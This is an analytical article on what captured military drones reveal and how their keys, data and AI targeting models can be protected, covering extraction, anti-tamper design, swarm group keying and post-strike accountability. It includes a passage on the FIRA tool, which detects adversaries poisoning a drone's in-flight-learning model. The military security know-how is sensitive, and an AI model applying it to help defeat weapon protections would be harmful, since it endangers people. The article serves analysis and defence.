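In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an anonymous engineer who said he was working on the aircraft said that Iranian specialists had jammed its link, forcing it onto autopilot. They then fed it false GPS signals, he said, so that it landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan. According to him, the two places were at nearly the same altitude, and the difference of a few metres caused the damage to the drone's underside. He also said that Iran had developed the method by studying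 less advanced American drones it had captured or shot down earlier.

American officials blamed a malfunction. One called the hijacking claim "ludicrous" in Fox News' *Iran Hijacked Spy Drone With GPS Hack?*, though officials could not explain at the time how Iran had got the aircraft in one piece. The Aviationist's *Infographic* (2011) notes that the RQ-170's lost-link procedure did not have it land by itself at its home base, which seriously weakens the engineer's story. American specialists quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* thought the technical hurdles were major but not impossible to overcome. The damaged underside does not settle the matter, because a drone that glided down after a fault could have the same damage. Iran certainly had the aircraft, but how it came down remains unresolved.

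What Iran learned from the captured RQ-170 is also uncertain. Iranian lawmakers said in 2011 that they were close to breaking the aircraft's "secret code", but no public evidence shows that they succeeded. Iran later presented two flying-wing drones, the Simorgh and the Saegheh, which resemble the RQ-170 in shape, according to NDTV's *The Beast Of Kandahar*. Industry sources in USNI News' *Iranian Copy of U.S. Unmanned Stealth Aircraft is a Fake* dismissed Iran's purported copies as cheap mock-ups.

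That verdict looks too sweeping. In February 2018, Israel shot down an Iranian drone that an Israeli military spokesman and a cabinet minister described as a copy of the RQ-170, Morris and Eglash reported in The Washington Post. Iran evidently had a working aircraft of the same general form by then. But engineers can copy much of an aircraft's shape from photographs, so the resemblance does not show that Iran reproduced the stealth materials, sensors or software.

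### The S-70 that Russia shot down itself

On 5 October 2024 Russia lost a prototype S-70 Okhotnik, a large stealthy combat drone, near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine. Its controllers had apparently lost contact with it, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming, and a Russian Su-57 fighter shot it down to keep it from landing intact on the Ukrainian side. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's S-70 Okhotnik crash casts doubt on Russian claims* reports that the wreck lay 16 kilometres from the front line. Russia then fired an Iskander ballistic missile at the crash site, but videos suggest that Ukrainian soldiers had already removed key components, according to The Independent.

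The best-supported finding from the wreck of Russia's S-70 drone is that it contained Western-made components. Ukrainian military intelligence says it found dozens of them, and TWZ's *Russia's S-70 Hunter Flying Wing Drone Downed In Ukraine* names American, German and Swiss manufacturers. Photographs also allowed some judgement of the drone's stealth. Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, an expert quoted in BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine*, thought the round engine nozzle and many rivets would make it visible to radar.

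Claims about the S-70's AI are less well supported. A Ukrainian defence expert quoted by Euromaidan Press compared the aircraft to a glider with radio controls, and early assessments found no sign of the advanced AI that Russia had advertised. But a missile hit the aircraft before it crashed, so examiners may not have found the relevant computer in working order. Some of the software might also have been on the ground or in the accompanying fighter. Ukraine has not published any keys, mission data or models from the wreck.

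### Small AI-equipped drones in Ukraine

Captures of small drones have produced more public information about AI, partly because there are so many of them. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a V2U that could probably navigate by comparing camera images with stored photographs. It also had a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card that let an operator steer it over the mobile network, according to *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*. Bondar reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 had such modems, while those from October and November had none. A person could therefore have controlled the earlier drones for at least part of the flight. Findings from captured drones can also become outdated within months. Cutting off the SIM cards might have hampered the summer version, but it would not have affected the version intercepted in autumn.

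In June 2025, Ukrainian specialists found an infrared camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer in a new version of the Shahed, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design (Khrystoforov, 2025, *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*). Tom's Hardware reports that investigators have now linked that computer to four families of Russian weapons. This helps trace suppliers, but the same computer can run different recognition software in each weapon, so a weakness in one may not exist in the others.

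A captured drone can also give early warning of equipment that will later become common. In 2025 a jet-powered Geran-3, a Russian drone related to the Shahed, ran out of fuel and landed in sand without exploding. Ukrainian specialists found that it carried a camera and a modem that could relay video and commands through other drones. About half a year later, the same equipment appeared in large numbers. The Kyiv Independent notes that the specialists could not have known from one aircraft whether or when this would happen.

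Russia also studies captured drones, and by May 2026 it had disassembled an American-made Hornet, the Starlink-connected strike drone that Ukraine uses against supply routes. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* says that Russia did not obtain the software that makes it work. This is possible, but Ukrainian media have an interest in reassuring readers, and Russian analysts who recovered the software would be unlikely to announce it.

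The Hornet's makers cannot assume that captures will be rare. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). If only 1% came down reasonably intact, Russia would have more than 100 to examine. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* confirms that Russian specialists have collected and studied many remains. To avoid telling Russia anything new, Militarnyi based its description of the drone on Russian analyses of the debris and on media reports.

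### Who owns a captured model?

The law of war lets an army keep enemy military equipment that it captures on the battlefield. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2025) explains that the capturing state becomes the owner and needs no particular justification. The individual soldier does not become the owner, and taking a drone for personal gain is pillage, a war crime.

The rules on seizing private property are less straightforward, which matters in a war where charities and volunteers supply equipment. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2022) discusses the THeMIS, an unmanned ground vehicle that a Ukrainian charity used for medical transport. A Russian research centre had offered a bounty for one. The United States would treat privately owned equipment as booty if it can be put to direct military use, while Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Norway limit booty to public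 property. Once a machine is lawful booty, the law does not separately protect the technology inside it. A state could therefore seize a vehicle for military use and hand it to a research centre to copy, although according to the article this would be contrary to the spirit of the rule against pillage.

In *From War Booty to War Learning* (Lieber Institute, August 2026), Samuel White, a researcher in military law, argues that captured AI does not fit well with the law's current understanding of capture. A captured tank remains recognisably the same after repairs, but a captor can retrain a captured model on new data and put it into quite different weapons, so its military value may grow after capture. White compares acquiring such a model to acquiring an institution's experience. He accepts that a state may extract and reverse engineer a captured model, just as it may dismantle a captured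 radar, and he concludes that the law needs a different understanding of capture more than it needs new rules.

White's argument is persuasive about copying but less so about learning. The models on small drones generally do not change in flight, and he gives no example of a captured model that became more valuable in enemy hands. Armies have also benefited from captured information before, as with the Second World War encryption devices he mentions. Ownership matters little in practice here, because when Ukraine copies the weights from a Russian drone, Russia can still use its own copy.

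White also notes that a captured platform may hold only a fraction of the system's capability if the rest runs on remote servers. That is much less true of a drone built to work without a link, which is harder to jam but has to carry the whole model, so an adversary can learn more from capturing it.

Existing law is more demanding about using what an army has captured. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to review a weapon that is new to its own forces, and the 2025 Lieber Institute article cites the view that this duty remains even if another government has already reviewed the weapon. White asks whether a retrained model counts as a new weapon. It probably should if the retraining changes what the model attacks, since reviewers would most need to know that.

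Soldiers may, however, use a captured weapon in an emergency without such a review. That exception makes sense for a rifle, which behaves much the same whoever fires it, but it is much riskier for a drone that picks its own targets, because the soldiers who relaunch it may not know what it will look for. The drone could turn back towards their own vehicles, which its makers trained it to find.

### Are cheap drones worth protecting?

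Some of this evidence supports the view that a cheap drone contains little worth protecting. The Ukrainian specialists estimate that developing an effective countermeasure takes four to six months, while Russia can modify its designs again after two or three, so a drone's design may have changed by the time an enemy understands it. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* likewise argues that advantage depends increasingly on constant redesign and less on having the most advanced system at the outset.

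Much of the technology is also public, so an adversary able to build its own targeting software has less need to wait for a captured drone. Anyone can download YOLOv5, and the developers of ZIR, a Ukrainian target-recognition system, trained its software on publicly available data, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. CNA's *Russian team 'misused' Claude AI to train a killer drone* describes a small, probably freelance Russian team that trained targeting software on scraped Ukrainian combat footage, sorted into "enemy" and "friendly". The AI company Anthropic, whose coding tool the team had used, disclosed the case in September 2026.

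The published figures are in months and describe the redesign of whole weapons, but some countermeasures are much faster. Suppose developers replace a model every ten weeks and the enemy captures a copy on the first day. A countermeasure that takes five months to develop will arrive after the model has been replaced, but sheeting or paint that takes two weeks will be in place for the remaining eight weeks, or 80% of the model's time in service. Replacing a model may also leave its weaknesses in place, because developers often start from the old weights and train on additional pictures. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many weaknesses survive such updates in a weapon.

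The price of the airframe is a poor guide to whether the keys and models on a drone are worth protecting. A key taken from a $500 drone can endanger every other drone that shares it. A model trained on millions of private combat images is expensive to make and worth protecting even on a cheap drone, but there is little reason to hide one trained on public footage that the enemy could also scrape.

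## How can the data, keys and models on board be protected?

The easiest protection is to load less onto the drone, because nobody can extract from a wreck what was never on board. A crew can leave out the return point if the drone is not going to return, load keys that work for only one flight, and install a model that recognises only the target types the commander has permitted.

*A compact end cryptographic unit for tactical unmanned systems* (2019) describes an encryption device that the US Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory were developing for unmanned systems that might be lost. It uses only publicly available encryption algorithms, so an enemy who takes it apart learns no secret method. It generates keys for each mission and destroys them when the mission ends or the device is compromised. It also spares crews much of the work of guarding and loading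 classified keys.

A stored map cut down to the planned route reveals that route, and twenty captured maps would show which approaches the planners prefer. If every drone in a sector carries the same larger map, a captor learns only which sector it was, so carrying the larger map can be safer. Preparing a separate package for every flight also creates more chances for mistakes like the wrong software load that spoiled the first Golden Horde test.

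### What each protection does, and what defeats it

Encryption at rest is only as secure as its key. A captor has no realistic hope of guessing a modern 256-bit key, so they look for the key itself. If it is in the same storage as the files, encryption only delays the captor. *Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture*, a guide to secure group messaging from the IETF, an internet standards body, recommends encrypting stored messages and keeping the keys in a dedicated mechanism on the device.

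Data that a drone only records is easier to protect than data it has to read. In public-key encryption, one key encrypts the data and a different key decrypts it. A drone that carries only the encryption key can encrypt its video and log as it flies, while the decryption key stays at the base. Whoever captures the drone cannot read what it has already encrypted. This does not work for maps or models, because the drone's own software has to read them.

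A hardware root of trust is a small part of a chip that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. In secure boot, it checks the digital signature on the first program that runs, that program checks the next one, and the computer will not start anything without a valid signature. This makes it much harder for a captor to install software that copies out the drone's secrets, or to change the authorisation limits and relaunch the drone. But secure boot does not hide anything by itself. A captor can also defeat it through a flaw in a signed program, including a known flaw in an old version that the computer still accepts. A signature shows only who approved the software, so secure boot would have accepted the wrong Golden Horde software if someone had signed it.

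Some chips have a physical unclonable function, which derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce. *Quantum-Resilient, PUF-Based, and Anonymity-Preserving Authentication and Key Agreement Scheme for UAV Networks* (2026) proposes sealing each drone's long-term key with such a function, or in a separate secure chip, so that someone who extracts the memory cannot impersonate the drone. But a captor who holds the whole drone also has the chip. The IETF warns that an attacker who can make such hardware sign messages can do everything the rightful user can, without seeing the key. The hardware still helps somewhat, because the captor can impersonate the drone only while that one chip works.

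Volatile memory loses its contents when the power fails. If the crew loads the key at launch and the drone stores it only in this memory, a flat battery or a hard crash will usually erase it. However, a drone that lands softly may stay powered, and memory chips can hold their contents briefly after the power fails. The drone also loses the key if a power dip restarts its computer in flight, and it can then no longer decrypt its model.

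Tamper detection relies on sensors that react when someone opens the case, cuts a wire or exposes the electronics to an unusual temperature or voltage. The sensors need power, and they detect only the methods of attack their designers anticipated. They are also hard to tune for an attack drone, because a catapult launch, a freezing night or a nearby explosion can resemble tampering.

Zeroisation is much faster if the data is already encrypted, because the drone can erase the key instead of overwriting the whole drive. At 500 megabytes a second, overwriting the 100-gigabyte drive reported on one Russian drone would take more than three minutes. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, and the encrypted data is useless without it. But the drone must erase every copy of the key, along with any decrypted data still in its memory.

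### The model has to work in flight

All these measures protect a drone better when it is switched off than when it is flying. To recognise a target, the computer applies the model's weights to every image, many times a second, so it must either keep the weights decrypted or keep the key and decrypt them as needed. A drone operating out of contact cannot receive the key in flight, so it must carry the key the whole time. A captor who reaches the drone before the power fails may get both the key and the model.

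A drone without a reliable link has to carry its model on board, because it cannot count on sending video to a model at the ground station. Computing on encrypted data is possible, but far too slow for live video on a small computer. Some processors have a protected area that other software cannot read, which helps, but researchers have still recovered model data from commercial edge computers, which run AI on the device itself. A more realistic aim is to make extraction so slow that the model is out of date by the time the enemy has it, or so expensive that the enemy would rather train its own.

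### Erasing without a command

An operator cannot remotely erase a drone's keys if the link has failed, and a captor can block later commands by carrying the wreck into a cellar. The operator may not even know whether the drone exploded. Remote erasure also creates a vulnerability, because an enemy who forged the command could disable every drone in the air.

The drone therefore needs triggers it can detect on its own, such as an expired timer, an impact without an explosion or an opened case. A lost link is a poor trigger by itself, since the enemy could then disable any drone by jamming it. Timers and case sensors also need a small backup battery, because the main one may be flat or torn off.

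Triggering erasure by mistake is dangerous as well as wasteful, because a drone that deletes its model in mid-flight still carries explosives and needs a fallback that works without the model. The software should withdraw permission to attack before it erases anything, and keep the authorisation limits until the weapon is safe. Erasure can also destroy the evidence of what the drone did.

Erasure is more useful for secrets unique to one drone than for secrets shared by all of them. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 flights end with the drone largely intact in enemy hands. An erasure trigger that fires wrongly on 1% of flights and works in 80% of captures would spoil 10 attacks and protect the secrets on 16 captured drones. That may be a reasonable trade-off for keys that are unique to each drone. It is nearly worthless for a model that all 1,000 drones carry, because the enemy needs only one copy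 and would get four. The chance that all 20 erasures succeed is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. To have a 90% chance of keeping the model secret through 20 captures, erasure would have to work about 99.5% of the time.

### One key or many

Drones that exchange positions or relay messages need shared secrets. If they all use one key, a single capture exposes the group, and the crew cannot use that key to send out a new one, because the captor could read the message. Tian and Westland (2025) describe the same problem in space systems, which their owners also cannot easily reach. They note that one compromised pre-shared key can expose all past and future traffic, and that removing a device is difficult without invalidating entire sets of keys.

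Giving each pair of drones its own key limits the damage when one drone is captured. A group of 128 drones would have 8,128 keys, with 127 on each drone. A captor who extracts the keys from one drone cannot use them to read messages between two others, and each remaining drone only has to delete the key it shared with the captured one. However, a drone has to encrypt a message for the whole group, or a key for that message, 127 times.

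Each drone could instead encrypt its messages with one sending key and give the others a copy. Ordinary messages then take little work, but recovering from a capture takes much more. Barnes, Beurdouche and colleagues point out in the standard RFC 9420, *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Protocol*, that the number of messages needed to recover grows with the square of the group's size. After one capture, each of the 127 remaining drones has to send a new key to the 126 others, which makes 16,002 encrypted copies.

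Forward secrecy means that a captured key does not unlock earlier messages. The drones pass the current key through a one-way function to make the next key, then delete the old one. The captor cannot reverse the function to recover earlier keys, but can use it to derive later keys and read later traffic. To stop this, the group has to mix fresh random numbers that the captor does not receive into the next key. Cryptographers call this recovery post-compromise security.

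Updating keys works well for a phone whose memory a thief has copied, because the owner still has the phone and the next update makes the copy useless. But an enemy who captures a drone keeps the device itself. The IETF guide warns that an active attacker can perform updates in the victim's name, and the group can then recover only by removing that member.

### Removing one drone out of 128

Some schemes have the whole swarm rebuild its key whenever the membership changes. *Authentication and Handover Challenges and Methods for Drone Swarms* (2022) criticises one such scheme for requiring too much communication and computation. MLS avoids most of this work by arranging the members as in a knockout tournament bracket. Each pair of neighbours shares a key, each pair of pairs shares another, and so on up to a key for the whole group. In a group of 128, a drone knows its own key and at most seven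 shared ones, those on the path from its place to the top of the bracket.

If an enemy captures a drone, the keys on its path in the key tree are no longer safe. Another drone discards them, makes new keys for its own path, and encrypts these for subgroups that exclude the captured drone. One encrypted copy can serve up to 64 drones, so a group of 128 needs roughly log₂(128) = 7 copies. Sending a new key separately to each of the other remaining drones would take 126.

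The exact number is usually higher than seven, because the sender can no longer use the keys that the captured drone knew. For the sender, the other 127 drones fall into seven subgroups of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Six of these are intact and need one copy each. The subgroup that contained the captured drone has lost its common key, so the sender has to address its intact parts separately. If that subgroup had 2ᵏ members, this takes *k* copies, and the total is 6 + *k*. Removing the captured drone therefore takes between 6 and 12 copies, which can all go in one broadcast. The average is about 11 if every other drone is equally likely to be the captured one.

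This calculation assumes that every junction in the tree has a working key, which is not true of a new group. If one drone creates the group and adds the other 127, most junctions stay empty until drones below them send updates. If the creator has to remove a drone at that stage, it must encrypt for each of the other 126 individually, so the tree saves nothing. The crew can fill the tree before take-off by having one drone from each pair of neighbours send a full update, about 64 updates in all. Each later removal can leave up to six junctions empty again. *Keep the Dirt* (Alwen, Capretto and colleagues, 2019) studied such membership changes while MLS was still a draft. The problem is worse for drones because those out of contact cannot send the updates that would fill the empty junctions above them.

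| Arrangement for 128 drones | What one capture exposes | Encrypted copies needed to remove the drone |
|---|---|---|
| One shared key | All the group's traffic | Cannot be done safely with that key; the crew must reload 127 drones |
| A key for each pair | The captured drone's own traffic | None; each drone deletes one key |
| A sending key for each drone | Traffic from every drone until it changes its key | 16,002 |
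| MLS, all junctions filled | Group traffic until the removal | 6 to 12 |
| MLS, newly created group | Group traffic until the removal | Up to 126 |

### When a drone misses the removal

Removing a captured drone from the group protects only the drones that receive the removal message. Barnes and colleagues designed MLS so that members apply every change of keys in order. A drone that is out of contact during the removal stays on the old keys and continues to accept the captor's messages as genuine. The captor can read what that drone sends, but its own side may not be able to after moving to new keys. The drone also misses any signed list of untrustworthy drones broadcast from the ground.

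The IETF recommends evicting group members that are idle for too long, because their old keys endanger both past and future messages. This suits phones better than drones that fly out of contact on purpose, since a healthy drone and a captured one may be equally silent. If a mission involves 25 minutes of silence, the idle limit must be longer than that to avoid evicting healthy drones, which gives a captor at least 25 minutes before eviction. *Quarantined-TreeKEM* (Chevalier, Lebrun and colleagues, 2023) redesigns the key tree to stay secure when some members are inactive, but no design can get new information to a drone that receives no messages.

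Credentials have to expire by themselves. A credential is a signed statement that a particular key belongs to a particular drone, and it can include an end time that other drones check against their own clocks. *Towards Secure Wireless Mesh Networks for UAV Swarm Connectivity* (2021) proposes installing credentials in advance so that drones do not need to contact the issuing authority during a mission.

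Battery life is a good basis for deciding how long a drone's credentials should last, though a poor one for deciding how long an authorisation to attack should last. If a drone can fly for at most 40 minutes, a credential that expires 45 minutes after launch will last the whole flight. An enemy who captures the drone after 30 minutes then has only 15 minutes to extract its keys and use them against other drones. If the credential were valid for a month, the enemy could have weeks. Expiry does not protect messages the enemy has already recorded, or the model on board, which works just as well after the credential has expired.

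Expiry also requires a clock that the enemy cannot change, which rules out satellite time, as it does for the attack timer. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by a second or two a day, so one that the crew sets at launch is accurate enough for a short flight. MLS's expiry rules are also too lenient for a weapon. MLS recommends but does not require checking the lifetime of keys in incoming messages, and it advises members to accept older messages whose signer's credential has since expired. This is sensible for a phone that has been off for a week, but on a weapon it might let a captor backdate a message, so designers should make the check strict.

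### Tests on unmanned systems

Britta Hale, a cryptographer at the US Naval Postgraduate School, has co-written much of the public research on using MLS in drones. In *Utilizing the Messaging Layer Security Protocol in a Lossy Communications Aerial Swarm*, Dietz, Davis and Hale (2023) tested MLS over unreliable links, in simulation and on real aircraft. They note that limited processing power and poor connections rule out many existing group protocols for swarms.

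Hale and two colleagues then connected a simulated ScanEagle reconnaissance drone, a real uncrewed boat and a ground station. *Multi-Device Security Application for Unmanned Surface and Aerial Systems* (2024) reports that MLS added 171 to 277 bytes to each message, whatever its length. That is 11 to 18 times the size of a 15-byte message but 17% to 28% of a 1,000-byte one, so the overhead matters much more for short position reports than for video.

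The ground station could steer the simulated aircraft while the group changed keys, but only at a low message rate. The team had to slow its software from 1,000 messages a second to 100 when it added key changes to a two-member test, and to 10 in the final test with all three members. Messages that arrived during a key change broke a member's connection to the group. The team blamed its own application, which had no service to keep messages in order. The test shows that MLS can work between different kinds of vehicle, but three members are too few to predict how 128 would behave. The team installed the credentials beforehand and did not test what happens when an enemy captures a member.

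*Securely Scaling Autonomy* (Rochford, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked seven open-source cryptographic libraries and concluded that MLS can support the size and message rates of a drone swarm. Cisco's MLS library scaled poorly when managing groups, while OpenMLS performed well. Hale's team had used Cisco's library, so it may have caused some of the slowness in the 2024 experiment. The benchmarks also covered threshold signatures, which are valid only if a set number of members take part. If a group required them for important decisions, an enemy with one captured drone could not approve such a decision alone.

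Keeping key changes in order is harder without a central server. If two drones change the group's keys at the same time, the group can split into parts that cannot read each other's messages. *Distributed and Decentralized Uses of MLS* (Xue, 2026), a working draft co-written by Hale, compares two ways to handle this. One lets members safely keep earlier states of the group, using about 10 kilobytes of storage for each change. The other gives each drone its own group, in which only that drone sends messages and changes keys.

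Separate groups prevent accidental splits, but the overhead of updates then grows in proportion to the number of drones. Missed updates also weaken security. According to an earlier draft of *Distributed MLS* (Xue, 2025), written with Hale, a drone that has not received a peer's update can keep sending, but an enemy with the peer's old keys may be able to read its messages. The draft advises members to remove peers that have not sent an update for too long, which again penalises drones that are silent by design.

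### American anti-tamper policy

Directive 3000.09 calls for anti-tamper mechanisms in autonomous weapons but doesn't describe them. The Pentagon's general policy is in the Department of Defense directive *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), discussed here as amended in December 2020. It makes delay an official aim in its own right, defining anti-tamper as engineering intended to "prevent or delay" the exploitation of critical program information. That term roughly means the parts of a system that give American forces a technical advantage.

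The directive covers urgent wartime purchases and exports as well as ordinary programmes, but it does not require every weapon to have anti-tamper measures. Officials consider the consequences of a compromise and how exposed the system will be, then choose "cost-effective, risk-based protections". For a one-way attack drone, exposure is almost certain, so the decision depends mainly on the consequences of a compromise and the cost of protection. The directive gives no figures for either.

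It does require officials to compare protection across programmes. DAU's *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, guidance from the Pentagon's acquisition university, also calls for programmes to be consistent about what they treat as critical. Consistency is especially important for AI models. If a cheap drone and an expensive missile carry the same model, and the model is protected only on the missile, the enemy can read it from the drone.

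The programme manager approves a list of critical information, and the programme writes an anti-tamper plan as an appendix to its wider protection plan. A senior acquisition official approves the list as part of both plans. Evaluators from outside the programme check the finished protection. Before any export, the Air Force, which manages anti-tamper work for the whole department, confirms that the protection meets the requirements. Programmes do not normally publish these plans, so outsiders cannot tell how many small drones have one.

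### Cost, weight and repair

The hardware is often cheap. A secure chip like the one in a bank card costs a few dollars at most and weighs very little, and many small AI computers already support secure boot and encrypted storage. Hardware prices therefore probably don't explain why the module examined after the Zaporizhzhia strike was unencrypted. It costs more to design and test the protection, sign every software update and get the right keys onto the right drones. If this work costs $1 million, it adds $100 per drone in a run of 10,000, which is a fifth of the price of a $500 drone, but only $5 per drone in a run of 200,000.

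Physical barriers also reduce performance. A sealed case adds weight and traps heat from the AI computer. On a drone that can lift 2 kilograms, 100 grams of casing takes up 5% of the payload.

Frequent changes to drones make protection harder to maintain. If protection takes longer to build and test than a design stays in use, it will arrive too late. Front-line workshops also swap cameras and radios, salvage parts from crashed drones and alter software at short notice. A tamper sensor reacts to a soldier's repair as it would to enemy tampering, and secure boot rejects unsigned software even when it is a useful fix. Crews who lose working drones this way have good reason to prefer unprotected ones. Loading fresh keys before each flight also requires a device near the front. That device may hold keys for many drones, so the enemy might gain more by capturing it than by capturing a drone.

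Individual keys, short-lived credentials and smaller data loads avoid most of these problems. They require software and careful preparation, but they add almost no weight and do not interfere with repairs such as replacing a motor. They are the sensible place to start for a $500 drone. Sealed cases and self-erasing chips are easier to justify when the drone carries a model trained on private data.

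## Can a weapon keep its secrets and still account for what it did?

Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could work out what the drone's software was looking for only because nobody had encrypted its computer. Protection that stops an enemy from reading a captured drone also stops a prosecutor, a UN inquiry or the family of someone the drone killed, unless the drone's owner helps them.

After a wrongful strike, an investigator needs to know what the sensors recorded, which model and authorisation limits the drone carried, and how the software labelled the scene. Suppose a drone sent to attack tanks hits a bus. The classifier may have labelled the bus as a tank, the crew may have loaded a target list that included other large vehicles, or the tracker may have switched to the bus from a tank driving alongside. Who is responsible depends on which of these happened, and the wreckage would look the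 same in all three cases.

When a drone has a working link, headquarters can keep its own copy of the video and telemetry. A drone out of contact may hold the only copy, and if its attack succeeds, the explosion will usually destroy that copy. The evidence survives mainly on drones that fail to explode, which are also the ones an enemy can pick up and study.

### Records an enemy cannot use

A drone can encrypt its log with a public key, so that only headquarters, which holds the private key, can read it. The drone can easily store the log, since 40 minutes of video at 2 megabits a second takes up only 600 megabytes. But if the drone is captured, the captor has the file and headquarters has the key, so neither can read the log without the other's help, and in wartime neither has much reason to give it.

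If the drone encrypts each flight's log with a different key, headquarters can release the key to one log without exposing the others. An investigator who has the wreck could then read the original log instead of trusting a copy that headquarters had selected or edited.

A drone has to sign its log entries as well as encrypt them, because encryption does not prove who wrote them. Anyone who extracts the public key from the drone can use it to encrypt a false log. If the drone changes its signing key every few seconds and erases the old one, a captor cannot rewrite entries from before the capture. This does not protect outsiders against a false log from the owner, who installed the first key and may have kept a copy.

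While a link exists, the drone can also send short summaries. A position, a label, a confidence score and the version of the limits in force might take up 50 bytes. Sending one summary every second needs 400 bits a second, a five-thousandth of the video's data rate, so it may get through when video cannot. But a summary with the label "tank" and a score of 0.83 does not show whether the object was a tank or a bus. The messages also reveal the drone's position, so a crew that wants radio silence will not use them. If jamming cuts the link ten seconds before impact, the most important summaries, those from the final ten seconds, will not arrive.

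Each summary can include a digest of the log so far. A digest is a short number that software computes from a file, and in practice nobody can alter the file without changing its digest. Anyone who later recovers the log can use the digests to check whether the part written before the link failed has been altered.

A signed record made before launch survives even if nothing remains of the drone. It would contain the drone's serial number, a digest of its model, its authorisation limits, the time, and the name of the officer who approved the limits. If the army deposits a digest of this record with an outside body before launch, it cannot later substitute stricter limits without being caught. The army must add a random number to the record before computing the digest, because there are few plausible sets of limits and someone holding the digest could otherwise try them all until one matched.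 The outside body must also accept only one digest per drone per flight, or the army could deposit several and later produce the record that suited it best.

Such a record shows what the crew authorised, which may differ from what they loaded. In the first Golden Horde test the weapons carried the wrong software, and a form filled in by hand would not have revealed that. The preparation equipment should therefore read the digest from the drone itself. Investigators could also run the recorded model on pictures of the place where the drone struck, to see whether it labels the bus as a tank. But without the drone's own images, they would have to guess the angle, distance and light.

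| Record | Where it is after the strike | Who can read it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted log | In the wreck, if it survives | Anyone who finds it | Exposes secrets, and the finder could alter it |
| Log encrypted for headquarters | In the wreck, if it survives | Headquarters, if it obtains the file, and anyone it gives the key | A successful attack usually destroys it |
| Summaries sent over the link | At headquarters | Headquarters and anyone it chooses | No images, and nothing after the link fails |
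| Signed record from before launch | At headquarters, with a digest elsewhere | Headquarters; the outside body can only check a copy that headquarters releases | Does not show what the drone did |

The state that launched the drone decides who else may read its records, except for the unencrypted log. The law of war obliges states to prosecute the gravest violations, but it gives victims no clear right to see a military log. Domestic courts may not help either. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed while testing secret electronic equipment, and three civilian engineers were among the dead. Their widows sued and asked for the accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court, without reading the report, let the Air Force withhold it. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment. A judge who reads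 such a record in private can check whether the secrecy claim is justified, but a family on the other side of a war is unlikely to get a case that far.

### FIRA: diagnosing a crash without the wreck

Even the side that launched a drone often cannot recover it. *FIRA*, a paper by Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues for the August 2026 USENIX Security conference, describes a tool for such cases that works from data the drone sent back during its flight. Georgia Tech's account of the work, *Research Gets to the Core of AI Drone Crashes*, compares the tool to a flight recorder.

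FIRA is meant for drones whose models keep learning in flight. An enemy can exploit this learning by showing the drones misleading scenes. In the paper's example, the enemy puts a marking on its tanks, and the drone's weights gradually shift until the model depends on the marking to recognise a tank. The enemy then removes the marking, and the drone loses its target and hovers, which makes it easy to shoot down or capture. The copy of the model at the ground station did not learn from the marked tanks, so examining that copy reveals nothing wrong.

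Before the flight, FIRA maps how data passes between parts of the drone's software, without needing the source code. The map also includes the groups of neurons that contribute most to each of the model's possible answers. During the flight, FIRA sends home selected sensor readings and commands, along with the latest weights of the most important groups. After a crash, it looks for an abnormal motor command and traces its causes back through the map. If the model is one of the causes, FIRA inserts the received weights into the copy of the model kept on the ground and uses an existing detector to check it for hidden triggers.

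At the lowest setting, FIRA selected and sent only 70 of 960 neuron groups, about 7%, over a connection of 0.1 megabits a second. Huang and colleagues report that this took 1.8 seconds on average. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that 70 groups contain about 100,000 weights, which would take 32 seconds to send at four bytes each. The difference matters because an update made shortly before the crash might not arrive in time.

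FIRA identified the cause in 46 of 48 simulated crashes. The crashes covered target following, obstacle avoidance, navigation and landing. They came from 16 combinations of mission and flight software, each run at three data rates, so the 48 cases were not independent. In one of the two misses, so many of the model's answers were corrupted that FIRA found some of them but not the one that caused the crash. In the other, FIRA succeeded at 0.1 megabits a second but failed at 0.2, because the additional groups behaved normally and masked the signs of tampering. It succeeded again at 0.3.

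A more serious weakness is that an attacker had corrupted the model in all 48 crashes, so a tool that attributed every crash to the model would have scored 100%. Georgia Tech says that FIRA distinguished cyberattacks from environmental and mechanical problems, but the 95.8% figure does not measure how often it would wrongly attribute a crash caused by wind or a flat battery to an uncorrupted model.

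The method also needs a working link. Huang and colleagues assume a secure channel and exclude jamming from their study. They argue that losing some model updates is no worse than a slower connection, but accept that losing too much telemetry breaks the chain of causes. If the link fails before the enemy corrupts the model, the ground station receives no evidence of the corruption.

FIRA would need further changes before it could be used to investigate a wrongful strike. Its search starts from an abnormal motor command, and a drone that flies smoothly into the wrong building may never produce one. FIRA also sends no camera images, which protects the privacy of people on the ground but means an investigator might learn that the model ordered a turn and not what was in front of the camera. Most small attack drones carry a model that does not change in flight, so their owners already have an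 exact copy of it and mainly lack the telemetry and images.

### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes an "Autonomy Under Law Architecture" for AI systems of all kinds, from payment software to weapons. An independent registry would tie each system to a legally responsible person or organisation, which for a weapon would be the defence ministry. A further document would record the officer accountable for the weapon and the authority delegated to it.

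The rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan would become documents that pair ordinary legal text with rules that software can check. A component called the legal interlock would compare each proposed action with those rules. It could allow the action, deny it, refer it to a responsible person or pass the decision to a control system elsewhere. On a drone, a dedicated chip would enforce the result.

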